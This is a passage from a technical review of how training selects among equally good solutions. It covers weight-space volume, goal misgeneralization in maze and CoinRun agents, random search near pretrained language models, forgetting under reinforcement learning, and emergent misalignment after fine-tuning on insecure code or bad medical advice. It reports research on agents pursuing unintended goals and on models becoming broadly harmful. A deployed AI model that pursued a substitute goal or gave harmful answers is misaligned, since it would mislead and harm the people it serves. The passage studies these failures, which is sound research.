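Binary weights may also contribute to the gap. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes the perceptron with binary weights as a known case in which training doesn't pick solutions in proportion to their volume. Practical algorithms end up in very dense clusters of solutions, even though these clusters make up a small part of the total. Small networks with continuous weights have a similar structure, with a few very wide minima among many narrow ones.

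### What can be proved about width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander and colleagues prove how width and depth affect guess-and-check in matrix factorization. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning a few independent rows determine the rest. The model multiplies several weight matrices together, with or without an activation function between them, and outputs the result.

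Their theorem on width covers models with no activation function and models with activation functions such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. As the width grows, the entries of a random model's output approach independent random numbers, so in the limit the measurements give no information about the parts of the matrix they don't cover. If someone measured 15 of the 25 entries of a 5 × 5 matrix directly, guess-and-check would match those 15 and leave the other 10 random. In the limit, guess-and-check therefore generalizes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With normally distributed weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k for width k. Gradient descent provably recovers the matrix in one such case, which has two layers, no activation function, small initial weights and suitable measurements.

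Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. A rank-one 5 × 5 matrix depends on only nine independent numbers, so 15 suitable measurements can determine it. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, the chance that guess-and-check fits the data but fails to generalize shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth.

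The depth theorem assumes that the model has no activation function, that its overall output is normalized, and that the hidden matrix has the simple form that depth favours. These assumptions may explain why depth hurt guess-and-check in Peleg and Hein's image classifiers and had mixed effects in the binary networks. The width theorem fixes the allowed training error in advance, so it doesn't rule out that a stricter limit would make guess-and-check work at any given width. The evidence on width is also mixed, since the wider model's random solutions did better than the base model's in five of six comparisons in the binary networks.

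### How volumes change with more data

More data also changes which solutions have the largest volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different numbers of images and then measured the volume around each solution on a common dataset. This volume included all weights, along straight lines from the solution, with a training loss below 0.1.

A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images scored 97.7% on new images, while one trained on 60 images scored 67.5%. Both fit the 60 images, but based on the loss on those images alone, the weaker network occupied a larger volume of parameter space, so larger volume didn't mean better generalization. A bias towards larger volumes would explain why training on 60 images never finds the better solution.

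As the dataset grew, the better solution came to have the largest volume of those compared, because the others no longer fit the data. For a simple network on MNIST, the largest distance the weights could move before the loss became too high fell roughly as D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training images. Ten times as much data reduces this distance by about a third, which in a network with 1,000 weights would shrink the volume by more than 180 orders of magnitude.

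Two other tasks, classifying points on a rolled-up surface and adding numbers modulo 97, did not follow the pattern. Training sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than those of networks trained on more data, though the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may have more total volume than a few large ones. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring one region at a time.

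Modular addition is also a standard example of grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted the training data. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, test accuracy rose sharply, and the volume shrank steadily. A bias towards volume could explain why the network memorizes first, but not why it later moves into a smaller region that generalizes better.

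### What the optimizer adds

Part of SGD's lead over guess-and-check comes from wider margins. Guess-and-check stops once it gets all the training examples right, while gradient descent can still lower the loss by moving the boundary between classes further from the examples. A Bayesian sampler that weights settings by their loss would also favour wide margins, so this part of the lead is compatible with the strong version of the hypothesis. But when Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, its margins were comparable to those of guess-and-check. Among networks with similar margins, SGD still had better test accuracy, so margins don't explain the whole lead.

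Gradient noise also influences which solution training picks. The earlier two-weight example shows how it can move the weights without improving the fit. Let s be the step size and g the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab, estimated from the current batch. One step changes a by −sgb and b by −sga, which multiplies a + b by 1 − sg and a − b by 1 + sg.

Suppose the best product is 0 and the weights are at (1, 0), which already fits. The average slope is zero, but in each batch sg is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Taking one step of each kind multiplies both a + b and a − b by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. Over a long run both shrink towards zero, so the weights drift to the origin, the most degenerate point in the plane. If a and b are the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden unit, the noise has removed the unit.

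If the best product is 5, the noise brings the two weights closer together instead. In the earlier example, descent in tiny steps kept a² − b² constant, so runs from (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) ended at (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5). A finite step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − s²g². Noise keeps g from settling at zero even after the weights fit, so both runs drift towards (2.24, 2.24) despite their different starting points. There the weights are equal and the loss is flattest.

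Similar effects occur in larger networks. Peleg and Hein review earlier work which found that SGD with large steps learns low-rank features, which vary in fewer independent directions than the number of units allows. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research in which training instabilities also favoured flatter solutions.

But batch noise can't explain gradient descent's lead in the binary networks. Full-batch training has no batch noise, yet it beat small-batch training in all nine comparisons on digits and in seven of nine on Fashion-MNIST. Small batches also made the results less consistent. For the base network with 300 digit images, accuracy varied from run to run by about 8.0 points with small batches and 0.8 with full batches.

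How much the training path matters depends on what varies. Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training data. SGD improved almost all of them, and the final networks had about the same accuracy and margins as those trained from ordinary starting weights. This suggests low path dependence, at least for average performance. Yet accuracy was 83.6% or 96.3% depending on the scale of the initial weights. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have another source of path dependence, because the current policy often generates the data for the next update and on-policy fine-tuning tends to find policies close to the starting one.

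Adaptive optimizers such as Adam give each weight its own step size, based on its recent gradients. Scherlis and Belrose conjecture that this partly cancels the architecture's bias towards simple functions, which would explain reports that adaptive methods generalize worse than SGD. The experiments on handwritten digits show little sign of this. Mingard and colleagues measured an average error of 1.88% with SGD and 1.53% with the adaptive method Adagrad, which they ran for 64 more passes after it had fitted the data. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, AdamW, a variant of Adam, scored 97.7% with the full dataset and 67.5% with 60 images, while SGD scored 97.9% and 68.1%.

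## Policies that earn the same reward but pursue different goals

Policies that tie in training can still act differently elsewhere, and a small maze is enough to count such ties.

### Counting the ties

As an example, a mouse moves around an open grid of 3 × 3 cells. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into a wall. In training, the mouse always starts in the bottom-right corner and the cheese is always in the top-left corner. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by the number of steps. A deterministic policy assigns one move to each observation, which consists of the positions of the mouse and the cheese.

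The best policies reach the cheese in four moves. They can differ in three ways:

- **Route:** there are six shortest paths.
- **Unvisited cells:** each path leaves four cells that the mouse never enters, so there are 4^4 = 256 ways to fill in the moves there.
- **Unseen layouts:** the cheese could be in eight other cells, with the mouse in any of the remaining eight. These 64 observations never occur in training, and there are 4^64 ways to assign moves to them.

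Multiplying these gives about 5 × 10^41 deterministic policies with exactly the same return. About 69 billion of them take a shortest path to the cheese from every cell, wherever the cheese is. About 1.1 trillion take a shortest path to the top-left corner and stay there. Nearly all the tied policies follow neither rule, so an agent picked from them at random would almost certainly behave erratically in a new layout. Trained agents often behave coherently instead, which means that training is more likely to produce some tied policies than others.

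More varied training removes ties. If both the mouse and the cheese start in random cells, only the 69 billion cheese-seeking policies remain optimal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats two goals as ambiguous if they have the same optimal policies in every training situation. It proves that when goals are ambiguous in this way, a training method that can return any capable agent with the best training performance might return one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof doesn't show how likely this is.

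### The first experiments

The first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. In one of these games, CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

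The coin did influence the agents slightly, since they missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible coin in the same place. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

"Go right" and "go to the end wall" also earn the same reward in training, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell them apart. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's prediction was highest at the wall, but the actor kept going through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right instead of to the coin, while the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin.

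In a maze game, agents trained with cheese in the top-right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner also used location as a guide, unless the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) later focused mainly on one of these networks, trained with a region of 5 × 5 cells, and redirected it with small interventions.

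A substitute goal doesn't have to match the intended one perfectly. In another game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys. In the test, where there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that rely on simpler features or that the agent achieves more often than the intended goal.

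### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to look for colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a less intuitive explanation. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. On black backgrounds, agents trained to find a yellow line split about evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green one. They differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and training mazes.

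The agents that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as expected if they relied on the green grid, where a yellow gem is visible but a red line is not. An agent's preference between the green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from an arbitrary choice between two equally good ways of detecting the goal. The original game may have increased this apparent preference, because shrinking the images for the network made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

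Out of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and still strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a few seeds would probably miss such an agent.

### Training against the worst case

Training can produce the wrong goal even when pursuing it earns slightly less reward than pursuing the true goal. If the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of a thousand, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most a thousandth of the available reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study these near-ties in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal does badly on the true goal in that level. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and that training gets within ε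 of the best average return. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere.

They propose minimizing the worst-case regret. An adversary picks the mix of levels on which the current policy has the highest expected regret, and the policy trains on that mix. If a mouse always heads for the corner, the adversary would choose levels with the cheese elsewhere. If the policy can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum then has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one it encounters after training.

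Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mix. The regret-based methods stored the levels on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short and trained on those, and some also edited these levels to make similar ones. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods led to the intended goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest method led to the intended goal in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

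That method edited levels and calculated the best possible return in each one exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple games. The alternative was to estimate it as the highest return the agent had achieved so far in that level. In the game with keys and chests, this estimate was so misleading that the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so its estimated regret there was too low. When no distinguishing levels appeared at all, the adversary could select them only if its edits created them. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels.

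In Elliott and colleagues' grid experiment, the mice often went for the corner before they learned to follow the cheese. Elliott and colleagues see goal misgeneralization as arguably a case where learning favours a simpler policy over one with lower regret. Making the levels that distinguish the two policies ten times rarer shrinks the gap in regret about tenfold, so by their formula for the critical sample size, the switch to the better policy needs more than ten times as many trajectories. This fits a finding by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that, with ordinary training, training for much longer improved robustness only slightly in one of their games. But nobody has used the formula to predict these thresholds.

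*Math for AI safety* (2026) poses a problem that is open even for a very small network. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play in a coin game, where the coin is in a random place in a fraction ε of the episodes. The problem is to calculate the probability, over random initial weights, that the trained network follows the substitute goal when the two goals conflict.

### Preferences after one or two stages of training

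In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They trained agents in random 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. The agents received images as input, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Because the maze contained no other objects, an agent could earn the same reward by pursuing red objects, crosses or any object.

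Each of the 12 possible goals combined one of three colours (red, blue or black) with one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy on one of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. They added 190 agents to these 108, for a total of 298. The added agents came from different training sequences, which introduced distractors, objects of a different colour and shape that had no effect on the reward.

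The researchers tested every agent on pairs of objects. Adding green and two new shapes gave 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To check whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability sigmoid(score of A − score of B). Under this assumption, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, should choose A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and on average the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This average covers all agents, with and without distractors, but excludes pairs where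 the agent was nearly indifferent.

In the 108 agents trained without distractors, shape generally influenced later choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly preferred crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red objects.

Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent formed a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, probably because it already went for red objects and had little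 to gain from learning about crosses. The order of training made a clear difference only when the goals shared a feature.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. In this subsection, w stands for these ten numbers, the latent variables. The method has five steps:

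1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has ones for "red" and "cross".
2. Calculate the object's value to the agent, v = φ · Sw. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how strongly training on each feature affects the value of that feature and of the others.
3. Turn values into choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability of reaching A first is exp(v_A)/(1 + exp(v_A) + exp(v_B)), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
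4. Simulate each training stage with 100 steps of gradient ascent on w. The simulated objective is the probability of reaching the goal plus τ times the entropy of that outcome, where the constant τ keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The final w of one stage is the starting point for the next.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the observed ones, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the KL divergence between them.

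The method fits only 57 numbers to the data and uses the same ones for all 298 agents. It can then predict an agent's choices from that agent's list of training goals.

Without distractors, a stage of simulated training that runs to completion ends when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Suppose 1/τ is 2, w starts at zero, and S gives all features equal strength and no effect on one another. Training on a red diamond ends when the values of "red" and "diamond" add up to 2, and gradient ascent raises them equally, to 1 each. A red cross then already has a value of 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "cross".

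| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The example reproduces all the main effects. The diamond keeps its value, red becomes stronger, the cross gains less than it would have alone, and reversing the order changes the result. It works like the earlier linear model, whose two weights had to add up to 2.

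The fitted S explains why a red cross and a red diamond had different effects. Feature strength, which acts like a learning rate, was 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Crosses therefore gain more value than red from a red cross, while red gains more than diamonds from a red diamond.

Brown and Young compared the method with simpler alternatives. The table gives the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted choices, so lower is better. For the last column, they fitted the models to agents with one stage of training and tested them on agents with two.

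| Model | Fitted to all agents | Held-out training sequences | From one stage to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Giving every agent its own score for every object would lower the divergence to 0.092, but this requires fitting 7,152 numbers and can't predict how a new agent would behave. Latent policy gradients achieve about 79% of that reduction, measured from the divergence when all chances are equal. They predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties, but in only 79.0% when the researchers removed the outcome of reaching neither object.

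The predictions become much worse when the stages before the last one are ignored, but hardly change when only the order of the stages is ignored. Order therefore explains little of the variation in preferences across all the agents, although it has clear effects when goals share a feature. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully describe these effects.

The evidence comes from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each training sequence has only one agent, so differences between agents could come from the sequence or from the random seed. In the experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the seed was enough to reverse preferences.

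### What breaks the ties

Simplicity is the influence that best fits a volume account. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on data in which colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the correct answer equally well. They then tested the networks on images in which these cues disagreed. Three very different kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, and the results varied little across ten random starts. Colour was also the simplest cue, in that the smallest network that could learn it had about 1,200 weights, compared with 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation.

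Scimeca and colleagues conclude that solutions based on simple cues fill more of weight space, but their evidence is indirect. They started from a network that used a particular cue, shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it on the ambiguous images. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while networks that used other cues gradually switched to colour. This experiment measures the size of a basin of attraction, which depends on the training method as well as on volume. The basins were larger for shape than for size, although the networks that used both cues relied more on size.

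A volume account also explains why the random seed matters only sometimes. If one solution has far more volume than the other, nearly every run should find it, as with colour in the image classifiers. If the two have about the same volume, the runs should split, as they did between the red and green grids. Pakman and colleagues regard large volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, so the volume and simplicity explanations are compatible. They also point out that whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data. The training data alone can't determine whether heading for the cheese or for the corner counts as good generalization.

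The effect of salience is harder to attribute to a single cause. A feature that produces a strong signal in the network can control the agent's moves with small weights, so more weight settings may respond to it. But a strong signal also produces larger gradients, so the agent learns the feature sooner. Both explanations predict that the agent will follow the more salient feature, and Brown and Young didn't measure the volume of weight settings that respond to each one. Neither colour nor shape is always more salient. Colour dominated in the image classifiers, while shape usually dominated in Brown and Young's mazes. The simplest explanation is that the networks and images differed.

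A volume account does not predict the effects of training history. If training selected policies in proportion to their volume under the initial distribution, given only the second-stage rewards, the first stage would not affect the final policy. Including the rewards from both stages could explain why early preferences persist, but not why the order of the stages matters, because a Bayesian posterior does not depend on the order of the data. Agents start the second stage with weights that already encode a preference, and many policies that keep it earn as much reward as policies that don't. A volume account could explain the effect of order only if volume were measured around those weights instead of across the whole initial distribution.

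## The weights around a pretrained model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Later training starts from the resulting weights. Brown and Young's agents were in a similar position in their second stage of training, but a pretrained language model encodes far more. It can do arithmetic, write code and imitate many kinds of speaker. Guess-and-check from scratch has no realistic chance of finding such a model. Near the pretrained weights, however, a small change may be enough to bring out a behaviour that the network already encodes, so the nearby solutions are the ones that matter.

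The distance to the nearest weights that produce a desired behaviour depends on the current weights as well as the current policy. Suppose the two-weight agent, which steps right with probability sigmoid(ab), has to learn to step right at least 88% of the time, which requires ab to be at least 2. The agent has the same policy at (4, 0) and (0.5, 0), so its behaviour has to change by the same amount from either point. But the nearest weights that meet the target are 0.50 away from (4, 0) and 1.66 away from (0.5, 0). If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to both weights, about 2% of draws around (4, 0) meet the target, compared with fewer than one in ten billion around (0.5, 0).

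### How many nearby weights do better

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise in this way to Qwen2.5 language models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. They define the solution density as the probability that a random perturbation ε raises the model's score s on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m]

Each entry of ε is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. With 500 perturbations per model, the share that did at least as well as the original (m = 0) rose with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

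When a model samples its answers at random, even a perturbation with no real effect would match or beat the original about half the time, so these shares don't mean that most nearby weights are experts. Part of the rise may therefore only mean that noise damages large models less. The stricter counts are more informative, and the share of perturbations that gained at least five percentage points also grew steadily with model size.

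Perturbations that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. To measure this, Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry. They subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1, so the result is 0 if all tasks rank the perturbations alike and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. The result increased with model size. Chance fluctuations in the scores also make rankings look unrelated, so this measure alone can't prove that the perturbed models are specialists.

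A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests where the useful neighbours come from. They trained a simple network to predict the next value of a one-dimensional signal, then perturbed its weights 1,000 times and looked for versions that could continue a straight line.

- **No pretraining:** small perturbations hardly changed the predictions, and no good solution was near.
- **Pretraining on waves, lines and other shapes:** the perturbed networks continued the signal in many different ways, some of them close to the correct line.
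- **Pretraining on lines only:** the network was already almost perfect, so perturbations had nothing to improve.

Varied pretraining therefore seems to matter, but Gan and Isola leave open whether it is also the main cause in language models.

### Random search as a training method

If good weights are common near the pretrained model, random search should find them. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes N randomly perturbed copies of the model, scores each on a small training set and keeps the best K. These K models each answer every new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. In the main experiments, N was 5,000, K was 50 and the training set had 200 examples.

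They compared RandOpt with three methods that improve the weights step by step, giving each the same amount of training computation. PPO is the algorithm from the CoinRun experiments. GRPO, a relative of PPO, scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. Evolution strategies repeatedly perturb the weights at random and move them towards the perturbations that scored well. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights.

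| Task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |

RandOpt combined 50 answers per question by voting here, while the other methods gave one answer. With 50 votes each, the other methods reached about 79% on Countdown. Voting also accounts for much of RandOpt's gain over the original model. On MATH-500, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights scored 43.2% before perturbation, 48.5% with the single best perturbation and 59.7% with a vote across 50 perturbations. GRPO scored 54.1% with one answer.

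Some of the improvement is also superficial. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's accuracy came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Gan and Isola found that formatting also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gains.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing any weights. They made each version of the model by adding a fixed random number to every token's logit, the model's score for that token as the next one, so that the version favoured the same tokens on every question. They then selected versions and took a vote, as in RandOpt. In a matched comparison of 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable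 in 22, and each was clearly better in three.

Even selection was often unnecessary. Gan and Isola had reported that a vote over random samples from the unperturbed OLMo model raised its Countdown accuracy by only two points, to 66.8%. Using their released code, Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% from such a vote, compared with 91.8% for RandOpt. This weakens the argument that experts lie near the pretrained weights, which rested partly on plain voting doing worse than RandOpt. Selection helped some weaker models, though. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, plain voting reached 24.9%, selected weight perturbations 33.2% and selected logit perturbations 40.4%.

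The selected weights also looked much like randomly chosen ones. For OLMo on Countdown, the best single perturbation gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. The directions of the top 50 perturbations were as unrelated to each other as random directions are. On new examples, a sample of these 50 averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for perturbations chosen at random.

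These results show that RandOpt's success is not good evidence for a dense region of experts. They don't rule out such a region, especially since Dufour and colleagues only tested language models with up to seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured density in models with up to 32 billion.

A more targeted search suggests that strong single solutions can exist but are rare. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) restricted the search to 64 random directions and used the scores so far to choose each new candidate. In most of their tests, the best of 200 candidates was at least as good as the best of 1,000 from RandOpt. On Countdown with the 3-billion-weight model, one of ten runs found a candidate that scored 34.5% on new problems, while the average was 19.7% and the original model scored 15.5%.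 Later runs never found that region again, even when they searched the same 64 directions.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Distance between models can also mean a difference in behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measure how far training moves a model by the KL divergence between its old and new policies. They compare supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns a new task by reproducing answers from an outside source, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and learns from their rewards. They claim that among the policies that solve the task, on-policy learning moves to those closest to the starting model.

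Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. Any mixture of B and C is optimal. Removing A and keeping the relative proportions of B and C gives B 80% of the time and C 20%. The KL divergence from this policy to the starting policy is 0.69 nats, the smallest of any optimal policy. The divergence is 0.92 nats for always answering B and 2.30 nats for always answering C. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use C leads to the most distant of these policies, while on-policy learning starts from the answers the model already gives.

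Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeatedly reweighting the model's answers by a yes-or-no reward, and fitting the policy to the result, leads to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. The proof needs a set of possible policies with a regular shape that neural networks don't generally have. It also assumes that each round fits the reweighted answers almost completely. Ordinary small steps can behave differently, even in the example. If the policy has one adjustable logit per answer, the logit of B rises faster than that of C because B comes up more often, and training ends with the policy always answering B. That policy is much closer to the start than one that always answers C, but it isn't the closest optimal policy.

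To test the claim, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, then tested older abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. They also taught a robot-control model with seven billion weights to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At the same accuracy on the new task, it left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

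The researchers compared possible causes of forgetting in a smaller experiment. They trained a network to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies scored equally well. They then measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

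In the small network, the size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. This is unsurprising, since very different weights can give the same policy.

Supervised fine-tuning can also cause little forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train a model on the correct digit labels closest to the starting policy, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Learning from wrong answers wasn't decisive either. On the science questions, an on-policy method that used only correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' correct and incorrect answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

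A later paper, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), also found that on-policy data reduces forgetting. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles images and text on five recent tasks, one after another. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59.3% right after training on each task to 48.5% after all five. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning still caused considerable forgetting, but about half as much as supervised fine-tuning.

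Luo and colleagues prove that the KL divergence on the old tasks limits how much performance on them can change. The divergence on the new task is a reliable substitute only if the tasks are similar. In their experiments, discouraging movement in the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks raised the final average from 55.9% to 67.3%, while protecting a random set of the same size raised it only to 56.2%. This suggests that which weights move matters more than how many are protected.

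### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they trained models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Experts surveyed before the result was public had failed to predict it.

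A model can fit such data equally well with a narrow solution, giving bad advice on one topic, or a general one, giving bad advice on everything. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why training finds the general solution. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the paper's model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones.

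The narrow solution was hard to obtain. Adding good advice on other topics didn't prevent general misalignment when one sixth of the examples were bad. With few enough bad examples to remove it completely, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. What worked was a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on other topics:

training loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other topics

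With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no harmful answers to the general test questions. With a smaller β, a model could also seem misaligned only on medical advice, but scaling up the learned change revealed general misalignment.

The researchers compared the two solutions using three kinds of small addition to a frozen model. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the activations of one layer. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights, and its rank is the width of those matrices.

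They first multiplied each learned addition by a range of factors to see what loss it could reach at each norm. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical examples with a smaller norm. Even at its best scale, the narrow solution had a higher loss. Part of this difference is expected, because training with a penalty gives up some accuracy on the examples in exchange for narrower behaviour.

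Next, they tested robustness by replacing an addition x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

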